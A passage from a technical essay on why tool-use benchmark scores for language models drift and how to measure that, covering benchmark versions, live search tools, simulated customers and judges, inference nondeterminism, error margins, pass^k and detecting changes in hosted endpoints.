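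Version 4.0 is mostly a maintenance update to 3.0, though it looks like a new benchmark. The maintainers chose the number because the changes make a new run necessary. Testers who want to continue an old series of scores can link the two versions by running the same model on both.

### Live tools and the date of the test

Some parts of a benchmark depend on the day of the test even if its files never change. For its web-search questions, BFCL sends the model's queries to SerpAPI, a commercial service that returns current search results. In one of these questions, in the file *bfcl_v4_web_search*, the model has to name the richest billionaire in April 2025, according to Forbes, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. It has to identify the tea, then China, then the person.

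The date in the question fixes the correct answer, but search results can still change. A search a year later may return newer rankings first, with a different name at the top, and the page that had the answer may be gone. The question could also become easier if someone publishes a page that answers all of it, turning a three-step search into a simple lookup. This item's answer key also gives Zhang Yiming, while the notes for its last step name Zhong Shanshan as the richest person in China, so at least one of them is wrong or refers to a different date.

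Testers can also change the search results by replacing SerpAPI with another service, which BFCL's instructions explain how to do. EvalScope warns that web-search scores may all be zero if the account runs out of search credits. With the v4 weights, zeros would reduce qwen-plus's overall score from 52.1% to 41.1%. The format of the results may also affect scores. Qwen-plus answered seven of ten questions in the standard web-search test and four of ten in a version without text previews, although the difference could easily be chance with so few questions.

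Real tool servers have similar problems. If one of MCP-Atlas's servers later returns different data, a model that reports it correctly can fail because the claims in the answer key stay the same.

### Simulated customers and judges that expire

The language models that play customers and grade answers are usually hosted models too, so providers can change or retire them. EvalScope's guide lets testers choose the model that plays the customer in τ²-Bench, so readers can tell little about the conditions behind a score unless it is reported with that model's name.

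A badly simulated customer can make a good agent fail, for example by forgetting a request or giving the wrong order number. Sierra acknowledges that it can be hard to separate such mistakes from the agent's. In τ²-Bench's telephone domain, Sierra therefore restricts the simulated customer to the tools and readings on a mock phone, which gives it fewer chances to invent details such as the signal strength. Customers in the airline and retail domains have no such phone, so the choice of customer model probably matters more in those domains.

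Replacing the judge can also change a score, as the comparison of three judges on MCP-Atlas showed. Once a provider retires a judge, testers have to grade new models with a different one, so old and new scores come from different judges. Testers can reduce this problem by saving complete transcripts and having the old and new judges grade the same ones while both are available. An open-weight model is a safer choice for either role, because the tester can keep a copy of its weights.

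### Recorded and simulated tools

Benchmarks usually deal with changing tools by no longer using live ones. StableToolBench, a revision of an earlier benchmark that relied on thousands of public APIs, saves the responses of real tools and returns them when a model makes the same call again. If a call has no saved response, a language model reads the tool's documentation and writes a plausible reply. Yu and colleagues used 765 StableToolBench tasks, with 2,098 tools. For tests of web research, *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaced live search with a fixed collection of documents that every system searches.

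Both approaches make it possible to run the same test years later, and a broken website no longer counts against the model. They also make the test less like real use. Saved responses cover only earlier calls, so a model that finds an unusual but valid route is more likely to get a simulated reply. The simulator may reply incorrectly or accept arguments that the real tool would reject. It is also a language model that may need replacing, which brings back part of the original problem.

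Fixed data also removes difficulties that matter in practice, such as services that time out, change their formats or return outdated information. A company may want to know how well a model copes with these. Fixed tools are better for tracking models over time, because changes on the web can't affect the score. For a deployment decision, a tester can add a few live tasks and report their results separately.

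### When an index replaces its tests

A composite index can also change because its publisher can replace whole tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. τ²-Bench's telephone tasks, τ³-Bench's banking tasks and Terminal-Bench 2.1 are now "legacy" evaluations and don't count toward the index.

Tests in which models use tools make up 70% of the new version's weight, but most of them involve programming, science or office documents. The closest replacement for the τ-bench tasks is probably AutomationBench-AA, in which models automate business software through its APIs. It has 657 tasks and counts for 5% of the weight. Its grading is also different, because a model that completes a task but breaks a safety rule along the way gets no credit.

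Replacing even a test with a small weight can move the index noticeably. If a model scored 90% on a retired test and scores 40% on a replacement with the same 5% weight, its index falls by 2.5 points. Some of the new scores can depend on which other models the company has tested. AA-Briefcase, which counts for 15%, uses Elo ratings, which rate competitors by their results against each other. Unless the company holds the scale fixed, adding a strong model can lower the ratings of models whose work has not changed.

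Outsiders can't fully check these effects, because tests with private material make up 60% of the index's weight. Keeping tasks private prevents developers from training on them and models from finding the answers online, but it also makes readers depend on Artificial Analysis to retest old models whenever it changes the index. To follow a model's tool use across index versions, readers should use the scores on individual tests and check the version of each one.

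## Measuring how far a score varies when nothing has changed

A tester can fix the snapshot, endpoint, harness and benchmark version and still get a different score the next day. To tell whether a three-point drop reflects a real change, the tester has to measure how much the score varies between identical runs.

### Why identical runs differ

Most of the noise comes from random sampling when models generate text. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The wording of τ-bench's simulated customer varies for the same reason, and Yao and colleagues use this variation to test whether an agent can handle the same request in different words.

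The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. The best-known explanation is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding discards the 0.1, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 gives 0.1.

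The answer to one request depends slightly on how busy the server is, which the customer can't see or control. The server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split up their sums differently for large and small batches. Batch size matters more than the unpredictable order in which the processor's parallel cores can finish, which many people had blamed. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, the results were identical to the last bit.

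A Qwen3 model produced 80 different texts when asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". With *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

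Batching can change benchmark answers too. When Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server running the inference engine SGLang, the model's answer changed on 33 of the 1,319 school math problems in GSM8K (2.5%). The score would usually change by less, since some answers become right while others become wrong.

SGLang and vLLM now have modes meant to prevent this, but they work well only on some models. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the exact numbers a model produces for its next token when the server handles the same text in different ways. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, both engines' modes failed some comparisons in every category, and only 193 to 256 of the 296 batching comparisons matched, depending on the setup. These figures overstate the effect on answers, because a mismatch in the last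 few bits often won't change the chosen token.

The modes are also slow. In Xin and colleagues' tests, they took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output could cut the throughput of a whole batch by 56%, and suggests that this is why people mostly use such modes for debugging. Newer methods slow generation down much less. Xin and colleagues' own system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings, and *CoRun* (2026) achieved 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference by controlling the shape of each batch.

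These tools help testers who run open-weight models themselves, but a score that repeats on one machine may differ on another. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and version of the processors can also change the answers. Making a run repeatable also doesn't bring its score closer to the model's average. If a model solves a task half the time, fixing all the randomness makes it always pass or always fail that task.

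### How one word changes a long task

Small differences matter more in tool use than in short answers, because each step depends on the earlier ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give an example from SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark. Qwen3-32B had to change the Paginator class in the web framework Django. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

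The first run guessed where the file was, searched only there, and later inserted the new code in the wrong place. The second run searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. Neither phrase was a mistake, but they led to different first tool calls, which gave the model different information to work with.

Runs usually diverge this early. With DeepSWE-preview, one of the other models, the median pair of runs differed by the fifth token at temperature 1 and by the 56th at temperature 0. Longer tasks have more later steps that the difference can affect. On one task from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests work in business software, the same model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs that began from an identical state.

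Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. In all six comparisons that Bjarnason and colleagues made, scores varied at least as much between runs at temperature 0 as at the recommended temperature. Lowering the temperature can also change what the tester is measuring. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against changing the temperature unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature.

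### Uncertainty from the tasks and from the runs

A score is uncertain for two reasons. The first is rerun noise, which occurs when a model passes a task on one attempt and fails it on another. The second is the choice of tasks. If the designers of an airline test had written 50 different but equally suitable tasks, the same model would probably have scored a little higher or lower. This second uncertainty remains even if the model gives identical answers every time and so has no rerun noise.

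For one run over n tasks with a score of p, the standard error that covers both is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

About 95% of the time, the true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score. If a model passes 28 of the original τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, its score is 56%, and the standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 50), or 7.0 percentage points. The 95% interval then runs from 42% to 70%, which is too wide to separate most models that people would want to compare.

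Rerun noise alone is smaller. Suppose that the model passes task i with probability pᵢ, and the tester runs every task K times. The standard error of the average score on those fixed tasks is

√(mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ nK).

Tasks that the model always passes or always fails add nothing to this figure, while tasks that it passes half the time add the most. If the model always passes 20 of the 50 tasks, always fails 14 and passes the other 16 half the time, its expected score is again 56%, but the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is only 0.08, so one run has a standard error of 4.0 points instead of 7.0. The 95% margins change with repeats as follows.

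| Runs per task | Margin for these 50 tasks | Margin for similar tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.8 points | ±13.8 points |
| 4 | ±3.9 points | ±12.0 points |
| 16 | ±2.0 points | ±11.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±11.3 points |

More repeats can make the figures in the middle column as small as the tester likes, but they barely affect those in the last column. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show that the variance of the score is the variance between tasks plus the average variance within a task, all divided by the number of tasks. Repeats shrink only the variance within a task, while adding tasks shrinks the contribution of both.

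Which margin to use depends on the claim. A tester checking whether a hosted model has changed runs the same tasks again, so the middle column applies. A claim that the model handles airline customers well also covers tasks outside the benchmark, so the last column applies. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes published evaluations that report only the variation between runs, because readers nearly always take scores as evidence of a general ability.

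Even the wider margin assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the kind of work the reader cares about. As Milletarì and Kundu point out, extra attempts can't correct an unrepresentative set of tasks. And if a benchmark contains ten variants of one booking problem, a model may pass or fail all ten together, so they provide less information than ten separate problems. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. The correction treats each group of related tasks as one unit.

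Testers also sometimes treat repeated attempts as new tasks. Ten runs of 50 tasks give 500 results, and putting n = 500 into the first formula gives a margin of about ±4 points. In the example above, the correct margin for airline tasks in general is still almost ±12.

The second formula needs each task's true pass probability, which is unknown. A tester can use the observed pass rates instead, but with few repeats this underestimates the noise. Dividing by n(K − 1) instead of nK corrects this. With a single run, K − 1 is zero, so a tester can't estimate from one run how much the score would vary on a rerun.

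### What pass^k adds

Two models can have the same average score and very different reliability. Suppose that one model passes every task 60% of the time, while another always passes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest. Both score 60% on average. Pass^k, the probability of success in all of k attempts, averaged over tasks, separates them:

| | Average score | pass^4 | Rerun noise in one run of 50 tasks |
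|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every task 60% of the time | 60% | 13% | ±13.6 points |
| Always passes 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | None |

The first model's pass^4 is 0.6⁴, or 13%. Its score changes from run to run, while the second model's never does. A single run can't distinguish between them, but a second probably would, because about half of the first model's results would change. A company may find the second model much easier to use, since staff can learn which requests to handle themselves.

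Real models fall between the two. In the original τ-bench tests, GPT-4o passed about 61% of retail tasks on average, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have passed some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally.

To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each task K times, with K at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for the task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

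C(c, k) ÷ C(K, k).

Here C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. If a model passes a task in six of eight runs, pass^4 for that task is C(6, 4) ÷ C(8, 4), which is 15 ÷ 70, or 21%. The benchmark's pass^4 is the average of these figures over all tasks.

Raising the observed pass rate to the power k gives 0.75⁴, or 32%, for the same task. This simpler formula overestimates pass^k on average, especially with few runs. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a business benchmark called Thinkingbox, sets out both formulas. It runs each of its 507 tasks 20 times, so the difference is smaller there. A task with 15 successes gets 32% from the simpler formula and 28% from the other.

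Both formulas assume that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes, the harness must therefore reset the environment between attempts. If the first attempt cancels an order and the harness leaves it cancelled, the second attempt is a different task.

### How much scores have varied in practice

To measure rerun noise, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 single-task runs. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points. A developer who ran the benchmark once before and once after a change could easily see a gain of two or three points that was only noise.

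Tool-use benchmarks can be noisier because they have fewer tasks. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran MiniMax-M2.7 on LiveMCPBench 23 times, and it completed between 55 and 73 of the 95 tasks. The mean score was 69.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points.

The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the gap between the best and worst run tends to grow with the number of runs. With 23 runs, it is typically almost four times the standard deviation. Comparing the standard deviations is fairer. The first standard-error formula gives the largest standard deviation a score can have between runs if chance affects each task independently. The score's standard deviation reaches that limit only when the model is equally likely to pass every task.

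| Test and model | Tasks | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs | Limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE-preview | 500 | 34.4% | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, Devstral-2 | 500 | 63.5% | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| LiveMCPBench, MiniMax-M2.7 | 95 | 69.4% | 5.4 points | 4.7 points |

The software-repair scores vary less than the limit, as expected, because some of those tasks are easy for the model and others nearly impossible. The LiveMCPBench scores exceed the limit by 0.7 points. With 23 runs, that excess could be chance, but even reaching the limit of 4.7 points would require all 95 tasks to be equally hard, which is very unlikely. Something probably affected many tasks at once in some runs, such as a tool server that stopped responding. A tester who sees this pattern should check whether failures cluster in particular runs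 before treating the whole spread as noise.

Artificial Analysis reduces noise in its Endpoint Accuracy Index by repeating the smaller tests more often. In the first version, the average 95% margin was ±2.9 points for three runs of BFCL-500 and ±1.6 for ten runs of HLE-250. The 25 questions about long documents were also run ten times and had the widest margin, ±4.7. Version 1.1 ran them 25 times, and the margin fell to ±2.6. More repeats alone would have reduced it to about ±3.0. The company had also corrected two answer keys and updated the model that checks the answers, which may account for the rest of the drop.

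These margins come from the variation between repeats, so they cover rerun noise but not the effect of which questions were chosen. That is enough for the index, which measures whether an endpoint matches the reference on the same questions, but not for a claim about how well a model reads long documents in general, for which 25 questions are very few.

The index also makes many comparisons at once. An endpoint counts as below the reference when its whole 95% interval is below 100, which would happen by chance to about one in 40 good endpoints, or two or three out of 103. Artificial Analysis found 24, so most of them must have a real problem, but an endpoint that only just fails the test may not.

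Very small tests can produce margins too wide to use. In Tang and Zheng's eight-run local tests, the smallest Qwen model averaged 34%, with a 95% interval of 9% to 59%, and Phi-3 averaged 38%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 75%. Tang and Zheng rightly declined to rank the models.

### Separating the model's noise from the judge's

When a language model grades the answers, some of the variation in scores comes from the grading itself. Grading the same saved transcripts several times isolates that part, because the tested model's output stays the same.

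*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured this variation by having Gemini 2.5 Pro, at temperature 0, judge pairs of saved answers to 50 chat prompts ten times each. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of the pairs. Across all 50 pairs, the average rate of changed verdicts was 6.4%. The overall winner was the same each time. Judge noise of this size matters mainly when two models have close scores.

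*The Verification Horizon* (2026) compared the two sources of noise, the judge and the model being tested, on a web-programming test that reports Elo ratings. When the same judge rescored one set of Claude Opus 4.7's work five times, the rating had a standard deviation of 8.5 points. When Claude produced new work each time, the standard deviation was 10.4. For Qwen3.7, rescoring alone gave 11.4, and the judge was the larger measured source of noise. Five repeats are too few to establish which source is larger when the figures are this close, but the judge clearly contributed a substantial part of the noise for both models.

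The variation across Vaghasiya and colleagues' 23 runs can't be divided in this way, because each run included new work by the model, a new list of key points and a new verdict. The researchers suggest rescoring fixed transcripts repeatedly, both with the same key points each time and with new ones each time. The difference in variation would show how much noise comes from rewriting the key points.

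The variation caused by τ-bench's simulated customer is harder to isolate because the customer's messages change what the model does next, so a tester can't hold one side of the conversation fixed and replay the other. In BFCL's multi-turn conversations, the user's messages are scripted and the grader is ordinary code, so variation between reruns comes almost entirely from the model and its serving stack.

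Repeating a benchmark averages out a judge's random errors but not its consistent ones. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examined how often judges accept failed runs as successes. One judge that used GPT-4o accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent. Judges tended to accept more failures from stronger agents, perhaps because those failures looked more convincing. Such errors can favor one model over another, and only a comparison with human verdicts or a code-based check will reveal them.

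### How many repeats to run

A tester can start by running every task four times and saving each result separately. The per-task results give a much better estimate of how much the score varies between reruns than the standard deviation of the four overall scores, which is very uncertain. The next step depends on what the tester wants to claim.

For a comparison on a fixed set of tasks, the number of runs depends on the smallest difference that matters. Let σ be the standard deviation of single-run scores and Δ the difference to detect, both in percentage points. Bjarnason and colleagues' formula simplifies to

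runs per model = 15.7 × (σ ÷ Δ)².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. With their median σ of 1.5, detecting a two-point difference requires nine runs of each model, and detecting a one-point difference requires 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. On LiveMCPBench, where σ was 5.4, even a five-point difference requires 19 runs of each model. The formula accounts only for rerun noise, so it can't show whether the higher-scoring model would also score higher on other tasks.

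When the claim is about tasks in general, repeated runs stop adding much precision sooner. In Miller's example, tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Two runs per task reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but unlimited runs would reduce it by only two thirds. After about four runs per task, extra money is usually better spent on more tasks.

### Comparing two models task by task

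Two models given the same test tend to do badly on the same tasks. Unlike a comparison of average scores, a *paired comparison* takes this into account by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task. The standard error of the average difference is then the standard deviation of those differences divided by √n, where n is the number of tasks.

Suppose models A and B each attempt the same 200 tasks once. Both pass 98, only A passes another 30, only B passes another 12, and both fail the remaining 60, so A scores 64% and B scores 55%.

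| Method | Difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the two averages | 9 points | ±9.6 points |
| Comparing task by task | 9 points | ±6.2 points |

With the same data, only the second method can rule out that the models are equally good, because it removes the noise from the 158 tasks on which they agree.

Pairing tasks and repeating runs together reduce noise more than either does alone. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that with one run of each model and no pairing, two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to about eight points, and doing both lowers it to between two and four. After pairing, most of the remaining noise usually comes from variation between runs, which repeats can reduce.

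The tester should give both models the same tasks and the same number of runs, then calculate each model's pass rate on every task. The tester should publish the average difference between those rates, with a margin of 1.96 paired standard errors on either side. Related tasks need to be grouped when calculating the standard error. The software library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations from the output of common harnesses. If the range includes zero, the test has not found a difference, but this is evidence that the models are about equal only if the range is also narrow.

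Leaderboard readers usually have only each model's average score. Wang compared a very large number of model pairs and found that, with one run each, the paired standard error of the difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. By this rule of thumb, if two models score around 56% on 50 airline tasks, their scores must differ by about 14 points before a reader can conclude that one is better.

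## Testing whether a hosted model has changed since it was scored

The most direct way to find out whether a hosted model would still earn its old score is to run the benchmark again. This measures exactly what the tester cares about, but small changes take a lot of runs to detect. Suppose a model that used to pass 60% of tasks now passes 57%. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs

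n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials on each date, where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. With 0.60 and 0.57, n is about 4,200. At 13 cents per task, which is what Claude Sonnet 4 cost on GeoNatureAgent, that comes to about $550 for each date.

Few people can afford to rerun a benchmark regularly. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions a project called DailyBench that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day. The project cost only $5 a day but stopped after 40 days because of the expense.

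### Rerunning the same tasks

The figure of 4,200 assumes a new task for every trial. A paired comparison, with the same tasks on both dates, usually lowers it. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, show that only the tasks whose result flips, from pass to fail or from fail to pass, help to reveal a change. The number of attempts needed on each date is then roughly

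n = 7.85 × flip rate ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

| Share of tasks that flip between runs | Attempts per date to detect a 3-point fall |
|---|---|
| 10% | 870 |
| 16% | 1,400 |
| 48% | 4,200 |

The 16% row fits the 50-task example in the previous section, where the model was certain to pass or fail 34 tasks and had an even chance on the other 16. Two runs of the unchanged model would give different results on about eight tasks, or 16%. The tester would need 28 runs on each date, or 1,400 attempts per date. In the last row the model has a 60% chance on every task, so reusing tasks saves nothing. A test that looks only for falls in the score needs about a fifth fewer attempts.

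To test for a fall, the tester counts the losses (tasks that passed before and fail now) and the gains (tasks that failed before and pass now). If nothing has changed, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Suppose 40 of 500 tasks flip, with 27 losses and 13 gains, and the score drops by 2.8 points. If nothing had changed, the chance of 27 or more losses in 40 flips would be 1.9%, so this is fairly good evidence of a real decline. A split of 22 losses and 18 gains could easily arise by chance.

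Flips alone don't show that a model has become worse. When Kübler and colleagues repeated the same run of a small Llama model on about 25,000 questions, 1.3% of the results flipped. Changing the inference engine or the hardware raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%, with no significant loss of accuracy. Storing some of the model's intermediate results at lower precision flipped 9% of the results and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, which the test identified as a real loss. With so many questions, the test could detect even smaller losses. Tool-use benchmarks have far fewer tasks and usually more flips, so they can't measure changes in accuracy as precisely.

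Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping tasks that never flip between right and wrong. They ran a set of 12,032 questions ten times, with some randomness, and found 5,604 that the model always got right or always got wrong. Leaving these out would nearly halve the number of questions and still catch 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. Dropping them is riskier for tool use, because a new parser fault can make a model fail tasks it used to pass every time, and this method removes those tasks.

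### Comparing samples of output

Cheaper tests don't grade anything. They check whether the model still writes the same kinds of replies to the same prompts. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several replies to each prompt from a reference and from the endpoint. The reference can be a copy of an open-weight model or the same endpoint at an earlier date. For each pair of replies to a prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculate

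distance = average match within the first sample + average match within the second − 2 × average match between the samples.

If both samples come from the same model, replies match as well across the samples as within them, and the distance is close to zero. To decide whether a distance is too large to be due to chance, the researchers use a *permutation test*. They repeatedly shuffle the labels that mark which sample each reply came from and recalculate the distance. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

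With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. (Watermarking slightly biases a model's word choice so that its text can be recognized later.) In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Replies from 11 of the endpoints differed from those of Meta's published weights.

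The method is less reliable than those results suggest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports power below 20%, and usually close to 5%, for detecting quantized versions of small models. The test also has a 5% false alarm rate, so at 5% power it flags quantized models no more often than unchanged ones. The same paper found that the distance between two copies of the same model could be large, even at a reputable provider.

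*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring service built on a similar idea. Every few hours, the service sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each reply to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how far the new replies are from the first set of replies, again with a permutation test. These "fingerprints" are based on the content of the replies, unlike the `system_fingerprint` string, which OpenAI attached to its replies.

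An hourly test at the 5% level would average more than one false alarm a day on an endpoint that never changed. Leshin and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from successive tests and report a change only when the total passes a threshold. In trials on their own server, they detected a new model family, a new version, a different inference engine and a quantized copy with the first fingerprint after each change. They needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

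All of these methods need a baseline from the time of the original score. For an open-weight model, testers can get one later from a reference deployment. For a closed model, they have to collect it on the day of the benchmark run because they can't collect it afterward.

### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return, with each token, the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Testers can detect smaller changes from these log probabilities than from the text alone. If a token's probability falls from 61% to 55%, a tester who sees only text needs hundreds of replies to notice, but one who sees the log probability can immediately see it fall from about −0.50 to −0.60.

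Chauvin and colleagues' method sends one short prompt, the letter "x", and asks for a single token. Because the log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, the tester repeats this N times on each date and averages the values for each token. If a token is missing from the list in one reply, it gets the lowest value in that reply. The test statistic is the average change over all tokens,

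S = (1 ÷ number of tokens) × sum of |new average − old average|.

In this invented case, two tokens appear in four replies on each date.

| Reply | "Hello", March | "Hello", April | "It", March | "It", April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −1.00 |
| 2 | −0.52 | −0.62 | −1.18 | −1.02 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −0.58 | −1.22 | −0.98 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −1.00 |
| Average | −0.50 | −0.60 | −1.20 | −1.00 |

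The averages moved by 0.10 and 0.20, so S = 0.15. For the permutation test, the tester pools the eight replies and splits them into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. Only the real split and its mirror image, with March and April swapped, give an S of 0.15 or more, because every other split mixes the two months and brings the averages closer together. The p-value is 2 ÷ 70, or 2.9%, so the tester can conclude at the 5% level that something changed. With three replies per date, the smallest possible p-value would be 2 ÷ 20, or 10%, so no change could be significant at the 5% level.

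Chauvin and colleagues compared this test with two others on 290 slightly altered copies of five small open-weight models. The table gives each test's AUC, the chance that it rates an altered model as more changed than an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Test | AUC | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
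| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

A test that compares log probabilities could detect even a single step of further training on one example. But only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses output tokens alone. It relies on prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. To find them, the researchers send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep those that produce more than one answer. Even a tiny change in the model usually makes one token more likely, so the other stops appearing. Testing five such prompts with three replies each gave an AUC of 0.9 and cost about $2.20 a year when run hourly. Over 23 days, the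 researchers monitored 53 endpoints and found eight lasting changes. Together AI had announced one of these in its changelog. On January 29, 2026, it began redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

Both methods are of limited use with the leading closed models. The second method relies on a temperature of 0 to make near-ties sensitive, but GPT-6 Astra and recent Claude models don't accept that setting. Comparing samples of output still works at the default temperature, but takes many more requests.

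### Four months of hourly checks

Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities to check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models and one affected xAI's Grok 4. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although GPT-4o did appear to change on Microsoft's Azure service.

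These 37 changes are only suspected, because almost no provider would discuss them. xAI and Fireworks did not answer the researchers' questions. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Most of the changes are probably real, because the threshold for reporting one was very high. Each hour, the researchers compared the latest 24 replies with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities moved by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The April change in the worked example had an S of 0.15, so it would not have been reported.

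The result for OpenAI seems to conflict with Ristea and Mavroudis's finding that every dated OpenAI snapshot they tested returned dozens of different `system_fingerprint` values. Both studies included the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which had no detected change between June and December 2025.

Both findings can hold because a steady mixture of configurations gives a steady average. Suppose half the requests for a snapshot go to servers that give a token a log probability of −0.50, and half go to servers that give it −0.60. The average is about −0.55 every day, so S stays near zero however often single requests switch between servers. If the provider then moved 90% of the traffic to the second group, the average would become −0.59 and S would be 0.04, still far below the threshold. Together, the studies suggest that OpenAI served its snapshots from many configurations whose overall behavior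 had no large, abrupt shifts.

Detecting no changes does not prove that the snapshots never changed. The 19 endpoints add up to 6.9 years of observation. If each had changed an average of 0.4 times a year, there would still have been about a 6% chance of detecting no changes, and a higher chance if the endpoints tended to change together. Small or gradual changes could have gone unnoticed however often they occurred. OpenAI's record was still clearly better than the average for all providers, which was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year.

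### From a detected change to a changed score

Detecting a change doesn't show whether the model got better or worse at using tools. Leshin and colleagues' service reported a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had moved the model to another company's hardware after a machine failed. Such a move may not change benchmark scores. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, an 8-bit copy of the small Llama model flipped 8.7% of the results but scored only 0.04 points higher than the original.

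Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on programming problems. Differences in distance explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences (R² = 0.392). A large distance is therefore a reason to rerun a benchmark, but not a way to predict the new score.

The opposite error, missing a real change, matters more for tool use. A test that sends the letter "x" and reads one token does not exercise the tool descriptions, the tool-call parser or a long conversation. The parser fault that made vLLM discard Kimi K2's calls would not have changed the first token's log probabilities. A lower output limit could also spoil long tasks without affecting a one-token reply. Anyone monitoring an endpoint for tool use should therefore add some fixed requests with tools, save the replies, and count how many contain a valid call. The full benchmark still needs an occasional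 rerun, even if these checks detect no change.

### Three faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts of two declines in model quality that users noticed before the company's tests detected them. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the first, in which three faults in the serving stack overlapped.

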